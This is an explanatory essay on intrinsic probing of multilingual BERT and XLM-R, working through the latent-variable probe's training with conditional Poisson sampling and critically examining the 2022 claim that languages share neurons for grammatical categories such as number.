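Training should make the correct labels as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum of $\log p_\theta(v^{(n)} \mid h^{(n)})$ over the training words. To avoid computing the average exactly, Stańczak and colleagues introduce a second distribution over subsets, $q_\phi(C)$, whose parameters $\phi$ they also learn. Multiplying and dividing by $q_\phi(C)$ changes nothing, and then Jensen's inequality moves the logarithm inside the sum:

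$$\begin{aligned}
\log p_\theta(v \mid h) &= \log \sum_C q_\phi(C)\,\frac{p(C)\,p_\theta(v \mid h, C)}{q_\phi(C)} \\
&\ge \sum_C q_\phi(C)\,\log \frac{p(C)\,p_\theta(v \mid h, C)}{q_\phi(C)} \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{C \sim q_\phi}\!\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid h, C)\big] + \mathrm{H}(q_\phi) - d\log 2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. In the two-neuron example with a uniform $q_\phi$, the logarithm of the average is −0.36 and the average of the logarithms is −0.38. The term $d \log 2$ comes from the uniform prior and is constant, so it does not affect training.

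Of the other two terms, the expected log-probability is highest when $q_\phi$ concentrates on the subsets from which the classifier predicts best, whereas the entropy $\mathrm{H}(q_\phi)$ is highest when all subsets are equally likely.

The gap between the two sides of the inequality is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $q_\phi(C)$ to $p_\theta(C \mid v, h)$, the posterior distribution over subsets for that word. In the two-neuron example, the posterior probabilities are 0.18, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.32, in proportion to how well each subset predicts. A $q_\phi$ with these probabilities would close the gap. Fitting an adjustable distribution to a posterior is called variational inference. But the probe uses a single $q_\phi$ for all words, and posteriors generally differ between words, so some gap will remain.

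### Two gradients

The classifier's gradient is easy to estimate. One draws $M$ subsets from $q_\phi$, computes the usual gradient for each, and averages:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid h, C)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big(v \mid h, C^{(m)}\big).$$

This is a Monte Carlo estimate, and Stańczak and colleagues use five samples.

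The gradient for $\phi$ is harder, because $\phi$ affects which subsets come up and a subset cannot change by a small amount. A neuron is either in or out. The REINFORCE estimator, which is also common in reinforcement learning, gets around this with the identity $\nabla q = q\,\nabla \log q$:

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid h, C)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\big[\log p_\theta(v \mid h, C)\; \nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(C)\big].$$

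The right-hand side is again an average over subsets drawn from $q_\phi$, so the same five samples can estimate it. On average, the update makes a subset more likely if the classifier predicts better from it than from others.

### Flipping a coin for each neuron

Both gradients require a distribution $q_\phi$ that makes it easy to draw subsets and compute their probabilities. Stańczak and colleagues tried two such distributions, both from survey statistics, where the task is to choose which members of a population to interview.

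In Poisson sampling, each neuron $j$ has a positive weight $w_j$ and enters the subset independently of the others:

$$q_\phi(C) = \prod_{j \in C} \frac{w_j}{1 + w_j} \prod_{j \notin C} \frac{1}{1 + w_j}.$$

A neuron's weight is its odds of inclusion in the subset, as *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) points out. A neuron with a weight of 4 is included with probability 0.8, and one with a weight of 1 with probability 0.5. Drawing a subset takes one coin flip per neuron, and the entropy is the sum of the coins' entropies.

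Poisson sampling suits this purpose poorly because it produces subsets of very similar sizes. If every BERT neuron has a weight of 1, the average size is 384 with a standard deviation of 14, so a subset of 50 neurons practically never occurs. Training can move the average, but the standard deviation cannot exceed 14 because each of the 768 neurons is included independently. The classifier therefore trains on a narrow range of sizes, but dimension selection requires it to work on every size from one neuron to fifty.

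### Choosing the size first

Conditional Poisson sampling fixes the size of the subset. The probe first draws a size $k$ from a distribution $r(k)$, which can make small subsets as common as large ones, and then draws a subset of that size:

$$q_\phi(C) = r(k)\,\frac{\prod_{j \in C} w_j}{Z_k}, \qquad Z_k = \sum_{|C'| = k}\; \prod_{j \in C'} w_j, \qquad k = |C|.$$

This scheme has the highest entropy of any fixed-size scheme with the same inclusion probabilities. In that sense, it adds no structure beyond the subset size and each neuron's probability of inclusion.

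For subsets of 50 BERT neurons, the normalising constant $Z_k$ is a sum of about $10^{79}$ products. Meister, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Poisson Stochastic Beam Search*, used the same distribution to choose candidate sentences in text generation, and they describe a dynamic program that computes the sum quickly. Let $W(n, k)$ be the total for subsets of size $k$ drawn from the first $n$ neurons. Each such subset either leaves out neuron $n$ or includes it along with $k-1$ earlier neurons, so

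$$W(n, k) = W(n-1, k) + w_n\, W(n-1, k-1),$$

with $W(n, 0) = 1$ and $W(n, k) = 0$ for $k > n$. With all weights equal to 1, this is Pascal's triangle. The constant $Z_k$ is $W(d, k)$. For BERT, a table of about 295,000 entries covers every possible size.

The same table makes it possible to draw a subset. The sampler goes through the neurons from last to first. If it still has $k$ places to fill when it reaches neuron $n$, it includes that neuron with probability

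$$\frac{w_n\, W(n-1, k-1)}{W(n, k)}.$$

Suppose four neurons have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the size is 2. The six possible pairs have products 8, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, so $Z_2 = 21$. The sampler includes neuron 4 with probability 7/21. If it leaves neuron 4 out, it includes neuron 3 with probability 6/14. If it does include neuron 3, one place is left, and neuron 2 fills it with probability 2/6. Otherwise neuron 1 fills it with certainty. The chance of drawing neurons 1 and 3 is therefore

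$$\frac{14}{21} \times \frac{6}{14} \times \frac{4}{6} = \frac{4}{21},$$

which is that pair's share of the total, as it should be.

The weights are no longer the odds of inclusion. Neuron 1 has a weight of 4, which would mean 80% in Poisson sampling, but it is in 16/21 of the pairs, or 76%. Survey statisticians usually start from the inclusion probabilities they want and have to find matching weights. No formula exists for this, and *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) uses an iterative procedure. The probe avoids the problem because it learns the weights directly. However, it has to rebuild the table whenever training changes the weights, a step Poisson sampling doesn't need.

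### One training step on four neurons

Take a plural noun with the activations $h = (2, -1, 1, 0.5)$ and a logistic regression for "plural" with weights $\theta = (0.6, 0.4, -0.2, 0.4)$ and no constant term. The weights of the subset distribution are again 4, 2, 1 and 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose training draws only two subsets, both of size 2:

| Subset | Input to the classifier | Score | Probability of "plural" | Log-probability |
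|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1 and 3 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Neurons 2 and 4 | (0, −1, 0, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0.45 | −0.80 |

The classifier's gradient for one subset is the probability it wrongly assigned to "singular", multiplied by the input. That is $0.27 \times (2, 0, 1, 0)$ for the pair of neurons 1 and 3 and $0.55 \times (0, -1, 0, 0.5)$ for the other pair. Their average is $(0.27, -0.27, 0.13, 0.14)$, and training moves $\theta$ a small step in this direction. A neuron outside a subset has an input of zero, so that subset doesn't affect its weight.

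For the subset distribution, it is simplest to take $\phi_j = \log w_j$. The gradient of $\log q_\phi(C)$ is then 1 minus the neuron's inclusion probability if the neuron is in $C$, and 0 minus that probability if it is not. The inclusion probabilities are 0.76, 0.57, 0.33 and 0.33, which gives $(0.24, -0.57, 0.67, -0.33)$ for neurons 1 and 3 and $(-0.76, 0.43, -0.33, 0.67)$ for neurons 2 and 4. REINFORCE multiplies each by its log-probability and averages the results:

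$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-0.31 \times (0.24, -0.57, 0.67, -0.33) \;-\; 0.80 \times (-0.76, 0.43, -0.33, 0.67)\big] \approx (0.27, -0.08, 0.03, -0.21).$$

Neurons 1 and 3 become more likely and neurons 2 and 4 less likely, which is right, because the classifier did better with neurons 1 and 3. (The entropy term, which this example leaves out, would pull the four weights back towards equality.)

But if training had drawn only neurons 1 and 3, the update would have made both less likely. A log-probability is never positive, so REINFORCE lowers the probability of every subset it draws, and lowers it more for bad subsets. This averages out over many draws, but five is a small sample. *SIMPLE* (2022), which proposes another gradient estimator for subsets of fixed size, found in synthetic experiments that the REINFORCE gradient was unbiased but had high variance.

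A common remedy is to subtract the average log-probability of the other subsets in the same step from each subset's own. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged. In the example, the update becomes $(0.24, -0.24, 0.24, -0.24)$, which depends only on the difference between the two pairs.

In *Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling*, Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour (2024) measured how much this correction can matter. They trained neural networks to classify images from 30 selected pixels. To learn which pixels to select, they used REINFORCE with a conditional Poisson distribution and drew five samples, as the 2022 probe did. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 63% without the correction and 92% with it. The corrected version also beat two established methods that use approximate gradients.

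A noisy gradient should do less damage in the probe than in the image experiments, where the learned distribution determined which pixels the final classifier received. In intrinsic probing, the researcher chooses the subset at evaluation, and $q_\phi$ only determines which subsets the classifier trains on. Even if REINFORCE failed to improve $q_\phi$, the classifier would still be trained on random subsets, which is similar to applying dropout to the input.

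### The linear probe as a special case

If $q_\phi$ always draws the full set of neurons, the expectation has only one term and the entropy is zero, which leaves the ordinary log-likelihood of a probe trained on complete vectors. With a linear classifier and an elastic-net penalty, this is the 2018 probe of Dalvi and colleagues. Stańczak and colleagues use the same kind of penalty in their own probe, so comparing the two probes shows fairly directly what training on subsets adds.

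The linear form also reduces the computation needed to search for neurons. A score is a sum of one product per neuron, so adding a neuron to a subset takes one more multiplication for each word and value. Evaluating the Gaussian probe on 50 neurons takes about 1,250 multiplications for each word and value.

Stańczak and colleagues also scale the entropy term by 0.01. For Poisson sampling, the bound itself shows why some such scaling is necessary. Let $\Delta_j$ be the average gain in log-probability per word from adding neuron $j$, and let $\beta$ be the scale of the entropy term. With the other neurons' probabilities held fixed, the best inclusion probability $\pi_j$ satisfies

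$$\log \frac{\pi_j}{1 - \pi_j} = \frac{\Delta_j}{\beta}.$$

A neuron that adds 0.01 to the log-probability is quite useful when there are 768 neurons. Its inclusion probability would be 0.5025 with $\beta = 1$, as in the derivation, which is barely different from that of a useless neuron. With $\beta = 0.01$, the probability is 0.73.

Entropy is never negative, so scaling it down can only lower the expression in the derivation. The result is still a lower bound on the model's log-likelihood, but a looser one for any given $q_\phi$. The looseness does not affect the mutual information estimates, which depend only on the probabilities that the trained classifier gives to held-out words.

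### How Bayesian is it?

The probe is only partly Bayesian. It has a prior over subsets and an approximate posterior, but training produces a single setting of the classifier's weights, not a distribution over settings. An elastic-net penalty is equivalent to a prior on the weights, so the result is a most probable setting, as in the Gaussian probe. The factor of 0.01 also makes $q_\phi$ much more concentrated than an approximation to the posterior would be.

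More importantly, the posterior does not answer the question that a researcher would like to ask. In the model's formula, the sum over subsets is inside each word's probability, as if every word had its own hidden subset. If one unknown subset encoded number for all words, the likelihood would instead be

$$\sum_C p(C) \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_\theta\big(v^{(n)} \mid h^{(n)}, C\big),$$

and its posterior would give the probability that a particular neuron belongs to that subset.

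Statisticians fit models of this kind using spike-and-slab priors, which give each coefficient in a regression some probability of being exactly zero. The posterior then shows which inputs probably matter. *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions* (2025) develops an algorithm for drawing from such posteriors. The algorithm also uses conditional Poisson sampling, but only as an intermediate step, to propose candidate subsets. The 2022 probe uses $q_\phi$ mainly to train a classifier that works on many subsets.

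### The test on random subsets

Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on multilingual BERT with 29 combinations of language and attribute, in Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. They scored each probe on random subsets of neurons, not on subsets the probe had selected. This separates the quality of the classifier from the quality of the ranking, as Antverg and Belinkov had recommended. It also lowers the scores, because 50 random neurons are much less informative than the best 50.

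The table gives the average NMI for the latent-variable probe with conditional Poisson sampling and for the two older probes:

| Neurons | Conditional Poisson | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | −0.18 | −1.20 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.78 | −1067 |

With 50 neurons, only the latent-variable probe does better on average than using the base rates alone, which would score about zero. The linear probe fails because its weights depend on one another. Suppose two neurons are almost identical and only the small difference between them is informative. A linear probe might give them weights of 5 and −5. If their activations are 2.0 and 1.8, the weighted sum is 1 and the probe assigns a probability of 0.73. Without the second neuron, the sum is 10 and the probability is 0.99995, although the first neuron is uninformative by itself. Training on subsets of neurons penalises such weights because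 they cause very confident mistakes when only one of the two neurons is present.

The linear probe outperforms the latent-variable probe on the full vector because it is trained for that case, while the latent-variable probe's weights must also work for small subsets of dimensions. The linear probe is therefore the better choice for a researcher who only wants to know whether BERT encodes an attribute.

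The Gaussian probe's score of −1067 is possible because the estimate has no lower limit. For an attribute with two equally common values, it would mean an average loss of 1,068 bits per word, compared with one bit for guessing by coin toss. The score is also an average over 29 combinations, which makes it sensitive to extremes. A single combination with a score of about −31,000 would produce the same figure even if the other 28 scored zero. The number of wins is more informative. The latent-variable probe beat the Gaussian one on nearly all combinations at 250 neurons and on all of them at 500.

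With 10 neurons, the Gaussian probe did as well as the one with conditional Poisson sampling. This matters for dimension selection because the search begins with small subsets. If the Gaussian assumption holds, the Gaussian probe computes the right classifier for each subset from that subset's means and covariances. The assumption is less likely to be badly wrong when there are few neurons.

### Right answers with the wrong confidence

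The Gaussian probe often had higher accuracy, even where its NMI was much lower. This is possible because NMI, unlike accuracy, penalises confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones.

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. They found that accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. Late in the training of one image classifier, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its log-likelihood got worse because it was too confident about the images it got wrong.

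The Gaussian probe is prone to the same problem because its log odds grow with the square of an activation. Suppose singular and plural words are equally common, and one neuron has a mean of 0 for both, with a variance of 1 for singular words and 2 for plural ones. If a singular word has an activation of 10, the probe assigns odds of about $5 \times 10^{10}$ to 1 in favour of "plural". This counts as one error when measuring accuracy, but it adds almost 36 bits to the total loss. The probe can gain at most one bit per word relative to a coin toss, so it needs at least 35 perfect predictions to make up for the mistake.

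With more neurons, a word is more likely to have an unusual value on at least one of them. The curved boundary between singular and plural may still be well placed, which would explain the Gaussian probe's high accuracy. So for some purposes the Gaussian probe is the better classifier, and its low NMI is not evidence that the neurons lack information.

Overconfidence is often easy to correct. Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's scores by one number, $T$, chosen on validation data. Dividing all scores by the same number does not change which is highest, so accuracy stays the same. A variant for the Gaussian probe would scale only the evidence from the vector and leave the base rates alone:

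$$\log \frac{p(v_1 \mid h_C)}{p(v_2 \mid h_C)} = \log \frac{p(v_1)}{p(v_2)} + \frac{1}{T}\,\log \frac{p(h_C \mid v_1)}{p(h_C \mid v_2)}.$$

As $T$ grows, the predictions approach the base rates and the NMI approaches zero. Scaling only the evidence can change some predictions, because it gives the base rates more influence. With $T$ chosen well for each subset, the estimate should rarely fall far below zero, and −1067 would be impossible in practice. Recalibrating the Gaussian probes would probably remove some of the latent-variable probe's lead, though it is hard to guess how much.

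Calibration also affects the choice of neurons, because greedy search compares candidates by log-likelihood. With the Gaussian probe, a neuron that improves accuracy but leads to a few extremely confident mistakes would score badly, whereas a search with a better calibrated probe could select it.

### What shared weights cost

Using the same weights for every subset lets the latent-variable probe run in minutes instead of hours, but it loses a substantial amount of information. For six combinations of language and attribute, Stańczak and colleagues also trained a new probe for each subset. With 50 neurons, the retrained probes had an average NMI of 0.36, compared with 0.21 for the latent-variable probe, so the shared weights missed about two fifths of the information that retraining recovered.

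This is because the best weight for a neuron depends on which other neurons are present. Suppose two neurons are exact copies, and the best total weight for their shared activation is 1. Each should then have a weight of 1 when it is alone and 0.5 when both are present. If the three cases are equally common, a reasonable compromise is about 0.67 for each neuron. This makes the probe underconfident with one neuron and overconfident with both, since their total weight is then 1.33. Training on subsets finds good compromises, but a linear probe with fixed weights cannot have the best weights for every subset.

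This loss affects the comparison between subsets as well as the overall level. Two sets of 50 neurons could be equally informative, but if the shared weights happened to work much better for one, greedy search would select that one. Retraining a probe on the most promising subsets at the end of the search would check for this and take little compute.

A classifier with hidden layers can adapt its use of one neuron to the activations of others, so it might avoid some of these compromises. Like the Gaussian probe but unlike a linear one, it can also use pairs of neurons whose correlation differs between singular and plural words. Pimentel and colleagues' argument for using the best available probe is another reason to try deeper ones. But Stańczak and colleagues found only modest gains from deeper probes.

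The gain from deeper probes may be modest because most of the accessible information is linear, or because the probes cannot reliably distinguish a missing neuron from one whose activation is zero. A simple fix for the second problem would be to give the classifier another input for each neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is in the subset and 0 if it is not. If the gain were still modest, the linear explanation would be more convincing.

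### Whether the neurons are the right ones

NMI measures how well a probe predicts from the neurons it receives, but Stańczak and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure whether the probe has found the right neurons. A tighter estimate on random subsets is good evidence of a better classifier, which should make greedy search more reliable. But nobody has a list of the neurons that encode number in BERT to check the result against.

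Testing the probe on random subsets also differs from using it in the search. Greedy search picks the highest-scoring of hundreds of candidates at each step, so if the probe happens to do unusually well or badly on a few subsets, the ranking can change even if the probe is good on average. Because several near-copies of a neuron may be equally informative, two training runs could also select different neurons and reach the same NMI. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how stable the selection is.

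This uncertainty also affects later uses of the probe. Stańczak and colleagues used it to compare the top neurons of the six languages, and other researchers have since applied it to the multilingual model BLOOM. Both sets of conclusions depend on which neurons the search selected and how well the probe predicts from them.

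## The 2022 claim that languages share neurons for grammar

Multilingual BERT learned 104 languages from ordinary text, with no dictionaries or translated sentences to link them, yet a classifier trained on its vectors for one language often works for another. In 2022, Stańczak and colleagues proposed that this happens because the model encodes a grammatical category such as number in the same neurons across languages. They tested this by comparing the neurons that their latent-variable probe selected in different languages. The results are good evidence for some sharing, most clearly for number. But the test compares the overlap between languages only with the overlap expected from random sets of neurons, so it cannot distinguish neurons that encode number from neurons that help predict many things.

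The first evidence came from the six-language study that introduced the probe, in which Stańczak and colleagues took the 30 most informative neurons for each language and attribute and counted how many each pair of languages shared. Two random sets of 30 neurons out of 768 share about 1.2 on average. For number, they found statistically significant overlap among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. These languages use three different scripts, so shared spelling probably doesn't fully explain the overlap. They also found significant overlap for gender.

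The evidence for case was narrower. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (Stańczak, 2023) lists the combinations that the study covered, including case in Arabic, Finnish, Polish and Russian. Of the six possible pairs of these languages, the study names only Russian and Polish, both Slavic, as having significant overlap. The list also includes number in Finnish, but Finnish is not one of the five languages that the study names for number.

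### From six languages to 43

*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (July 2022) extended the comparison to 14 categories and three models: multilingual BERT and the base and large versions of XLM-R. Stańczak and colleagues used every language in Universal Dependencies 2.1 that both BERT and XLM-R support. They count 43 languages, but their appendix lists 42, which matches the 861 language pairs they report for part of speech. Thirty-two of the 42 are Indo-European, so 58% of the part-of-speech comparisons are between two Indo-European languages.

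For each combination of language and category, the researchers trained a linear latent-variable probe with Poisson sampling on the last layer of the model. They then used greedy search to pick the 50 most informative neurons. Neuron overlap is the share of these 50 neurons that two languages have in common for the same category.

They kept the dictionary forms in each portion of the data separate and also discarded any form with fewer than 20 occurrences. In a small treebank, only a few hundred words are that common, and many are pronouns, auxiliaries and other function words. The selected neurons for some languages may therefore reflect how the model represents a small set of very frequent words.

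### How much overlap chance allows

If each language's top 50 neurons were chosen at random from the 768 in multilingual BERT or XLM-R-base, two languages would share 50 × 50 / 768, or 3.3 neurons, on average. For XLM-R-large, which has 1,024 neurons, the figure is 2.4. Stańczak and colleagues observed an average overlap of about 20%, or 10 neurons, which is three to four times as many as expected by chance.

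To test a single pair of languages, they estimated how often two random sets would share at least as many neurons as that pair does. They used a permutation test, which draws random sets over and over and counts. A formula also gives the exact probability. For 768 neurons, the chance of sharing at least $m$ is

$$P(X \ge m) = \sum_{i=m}^{50} \frac{\binom{50}{i}\binom{718}{50-i}}{\binom{768}{50}}.$$

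The numerator counts the ways to choose $i$ neurons from the other language's 50 and the remaining $50-i$ from the 718 outside it. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Shared neurons, at least | 768 neurons | 1,024 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.037 | 0.0085 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 0.0020 |
| 9 | 0.0032 | 0.00041 |
| 10 | 0.00077 | 0.000072 |
| 11 | 0.00016 | 0.000011 |
| 12 | 0.000029 | 0.0000015 |

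For one pair of languages, seven shared neurons would be significant at the usual 5% level. But there are 666 language pairs for grammatical number, and if each language's set of neurons were random, about 24 of those pairs would share seven or more.

Stańczak and colleagues therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the pairs from the smallest probability to the largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/666, or 0.000075, the next below 0.05/665, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first pair that fails. This keeps the chance of even one false positive among the 666 pairs at 5% or less. This holds even if the tests depend on each other, which matters because each language appears in 36 pairs.

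If each category in each model is treated as its own family of tests, two languages must share 12 neurons to count as significant for number in multilingual BERT. Sharing 11 would be enough only if fewer than 312 pairs were left to test, but the procedure stops with about 400 left. An average pair shares 10 neurons, so it does not count as significant, even though random sets share that many less than once in a thousand draws. A pair that is not significant may therefore still share more neurons than expected by chance.

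Categories with fewer pairs need fewer shared neurons to pass the first test. Mood (the difference between "you go" and the command "go!") has 105 pairs and needs 11, while comparison ("big", "bigger") has 10 pairs and needs nine.

### Number against everything else

The table gives the share of language pairs with significant overlap for the larger grammatical categories and for the category "comparison". The last two rows are averages calculated from the published percentages and weighted by the number of pairs.

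| Category | Pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 861 | 4% | 27% | 70% |
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Person | 276 | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Aspect | 153 | 3% | 10% | 9% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Comparison | 10 | 20% | 90% | 50% |
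| All 14 categories | 3,196 | 14% | 30% | 42% |
| All except number and part of speech | 1,669 | 9% | 23% | 14% |

In all three models, most pairs do not overlap significantly. In multilingual BERT, grammatical number accounts for 266 of the roughly 456 significant pairs, so the paper's title fits number much better than it fits tense, case or mood.

Stańczak and colleagues also single out comparison and polarity (whether a word is negated) as categories with a lot of sharing. The results for comparison come from only five languages (German, Swedish, Czech, Slovak and Finnish), and those for polarity from only three (Turkish, Czech and Slovak). Czech and Slovak are so similar that their speakers can largely understand one another.

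One explanation they offer for the differences is that sharing neurons is harder when a category has many values. This is plausible because the probe selects neurons that help to separate all the values at once, and the study compares whole lists of selected neurons. For example, German has four cases and Finnish has many more. Even if both languages used the same neurons for the accusative, much of the Finnish list would be neurons for cases that German lacks.

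The correlations support this mainly for case. Stańczak and colleagues correlated the number of values a language has for a category with its average overlap with other languages. For case, the correlation ranged from −0.34 to −0.41 across the three models. For tense, it was around −0.15, and for number and person it was slightly positive.

### Whether larger models share less

According to Stańczak and colleagues, XLM-R-large shares fewer neurons between languages than XLM-R-base. They suggest that a small model has to reuse neurons to handle many languages, while a large one has room to encode them separately. Yet 42% of language pairs overlap significantly in the large model, compared with 30% in the base model.

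Number and part of speech, which make up almost half of all pairs, account for the whole increase. The share of significant pairs falls in 11 of the other 12 categories and is zero in both models for the twelfth, possession. If every category counts equally, the average share falls from 32% to 25%. The plot that Stańczak and colleagues cite to support their statement shows nine categories and leaves out part of speech, where the share rises from 27% to 70%.

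Model width also affects the two measures differently. Moving from 768 to 1,024 neurons lowers the overlap expected by chance from 6.5% to 4.9%, so average overlap would drop slightly even between random sets. The lower chance overlap also makes significance easier to reach. For grammatical number, a pair needs 12 shared neurons in XLM-R-base but only 10 in XLM-R-large. Because the average pair shares about 10, many pairs could reach the lower threshold without sharing any more neurons than before. This might explain most of the rise for number, but perhaps only some of the larger jump for part of speech.

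Except for number and part of speech, the evidence for the claim about model size is fairly good, because a smaller share of language pairs have significant overlap in the larger model, even though significance there requires fewer shared neurons. But the evidence comes from one pair of models, which differ in depth as well as width. Using the top 50 neurons in the smaller model and the top 67 in the larger, 6.5% of each, would remove the effect of width on chance overlap.

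The comparison between multilingual BERT and XLM-R-base is less sensitive to these problems because both have 768 neurons. XLM-R-base has at least as many significant pairs as multilingual BERT in every category. Stańczak and colleagues attribute this to its larger training data, which is plausible, but the models also differ in text source, vocabulary and training procedure.

### Related languages and amounts of text

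In XLM-R-base, languages tended to share more neurons with their close relatives than with other languages. Stańczak and colleagues found this by comparing each language's average overlap with languages inside and outside its genus, a group of closely related languages such as Baltic or Slavic.

Either shared grammar or shared vocabulary would produce this pattern. Related languages have many words in common, and both models split words into pieces that languages can share. Before this study, many researchers thought such shared pieces were the main reason multilingual models generalise. Stańczak and colleagues proposed that models align grammatical markers even without shared words, but they did not measure vocabulary overlap. Keeping dictionary forms separate within each language does not remove this overlap, since a Czech word in the training data can still have a near-identical Slovak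 counterpart.

Hindi and Urdu, which are both in the study, would be a useful test of whether shared spelling explains the overlap, because their grammars are nearly the same but their scripts are different. If they shared as many neurons as Czech and Slovak, spelling would be a poor explanation. The paper does not discuss this pair separately. The six-language study offers similar evidence, since it found overlap for case between Russian, which uses Cyrillic, and Polish, which uses Latin letters.

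Overlap also tends to be higher between languages with similar syntax, as measured by a database of typological features. The correlation is strongest for animacy, but that result depends heavily on Basque. The animacy data cover Basque and seven Slavic languages, so 21 of the 28 language pairs are entirely Slavic and the other seven include Basque. If Basque differs from the Slavic languages in syntax and shares fewer neurons with them, that alone could produce a strong correlation. Stańczak and colleagues caution that these patterns depend on whether a category is typical of one language genus.

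They call the correlation between overlap and the amount of pretraining data "very high", but the values printed above the figure's caption for data size range from −0.16 to 0.65 over nine categories and three models, with a median of 0.29. For number, which has more significant pairs than any category except part of speech, the values are between 0.17 and 0.30. The highest values are for animacy, which has eight languages, and definiteness, which has ten. With eight languages, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level.

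Stańczak and colleagues suggest that more data gives a language better representations, which are therefore more entangled with those of other languages. Measurement error could produce the same correlation. If a model represents a language poorly, its most informative neurons are harder to identify, so more of the neurons the search selects are random. That lowers the language's measured overlap with every other language, even if the model uses the same neurons for all of them.

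### A different ranking gives a different answer

Antverg and Belinkov measured overlap at about the same time in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, using three ways of ranking neurons. In layer 7 of multilingual BERT, Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons for grammatical number under the mean-difference ranking, whereas two random sets of 100 would share about 13. Languages also shared many neurons for other attributes under this ranking. The linear-weight ranking gave less overlap, and the Gaussian ranking gave almost none.

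The vectors were the same in all three cases, so these differences come from the rankings. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that the Gaussian ranking's inconsistency may be a weakness. One likely reason for the inconsistency is that greedy search skips near-copies of neurons it has already chosen, and small differences in the data decide which copy it takes first. The mean-difference ranking includes all the near-copies.

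The 43-language study also used greedy search, so its overlap figures could understate how much languages share. Suppose a model encodes grammatical number in 50 groups of five near-identical neurons, and every language uses all 250. If the search picks one neuron at random from each group, its picks for two languages will match in a fifth of the groups on average. The measured overlap would then be about 10 of the top 50 neurons, or 20%, even though the model encodes number identically in both languages.

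Comparing groups of correlated neurons instead of single ones would address this. Two languages would count as agreeing if their lists included neurons from the same group. One could also train two probes to predict number in Spanish, one using the top 50 neurons for French and the other using the top 50 for Spanish, and compare how well they do.

### Neurons that help with everything

Overlap could also overstate how much grammar languages share. Some neurons might rank highly for almost any category in any language. Two languages would then share these neurons for both number and tense, so the overlap would not be evidence of a common encoding of number.

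Just eight such neurons could produce this much overlap. If they were in every top-50 list and the other 42 neurons in each list were random, two lists would share 10.3 neurons on average, again about 20%. The permutation test would find many of these pairs significant, because it checks only whether two lists share more neurons than random sets would.

Antverg and Belinkov compared every combination of language and attribute with every other, including combinations with different attributes. When they ranked neurons in layer 7 of XLM-R by mean difference, the overlap between top-ranked neurons was never below chance and was usually above it. They suggest that some neurons encode several attributes. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was below chance for some pairs of combinations.

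The mean-difference ranking is especially prone to this effect because it does not account for how much a neuron's activation varies. A neuron with widely varying activation could rank near the top for every attribute but predict all of them poorly.

Outlier dimensions, which are neurons with unusually large activations, are the obvious candidates for general-purpose neurons. Rajaee and Pilehvar found no major ones in the last layer of multilingual BERT, the layer that the 43-language study used, so they are unlikely to explain the BERT results. The finding may not carry over to XLM-R. General-purpose neurons might also partly explain why XLM-R-base has more overlap than BERT in both studies. It may have more of these neurons rather than a more unified grammar.

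This explanation doesn't fully account for the differences between categories. If the same eight neurons were in every list, more than a third of the mood pairs in multilingual BERT would share 11 or more neurons, enough to be significant, but none of the 105 pairs did. Number has a higher threshold for significance, yet 40% of its pairs met it. The neurons shared for number must therefore have some connection to number, unless the lists for mood are much noisier.

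That connection could still be indirect. Suppose 30% of nouns but only 10% of pronouns are plural in each of two languages. A neuron that distinguishes nouns from pronouns would help a probe predict number in both languages, even if its activation were the same for singular and plural nouns. Probing only nouns would rule out this explanation.

The existing lists of top neurons could also provide a better baseline without any new training. For each pair of languages, one could compare the overlap for the same category, such as number in Polish and number in Finnish, with the overlap for different categories, such as number in Polish and tense in Finnish. Only the amount by which the same-category overlap is larger would be evidence of a shared encoding of number.

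Even a clear excess would show only that the probe relies on the same neurons in both languages. *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax* tests more narrowly whether the same individual units in multilingual BERT and XLM-R respond to number agreement across languages. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) study agreement neurons with causal methods in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*.

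### How the search chose its neurons

Stańczak and colleagues used the Poisson version of their probe because it is faster, but it performs worse than the conditional Poisson version on small sets of neurons, where greedy search makes its first choices. In the six-language study, the Poisson version's average NMI was −0.18 on random sets of 10 neurons and 0.03 on random sets of 50, compared with 0.04 and 0.18 for the conditional Poisson version.

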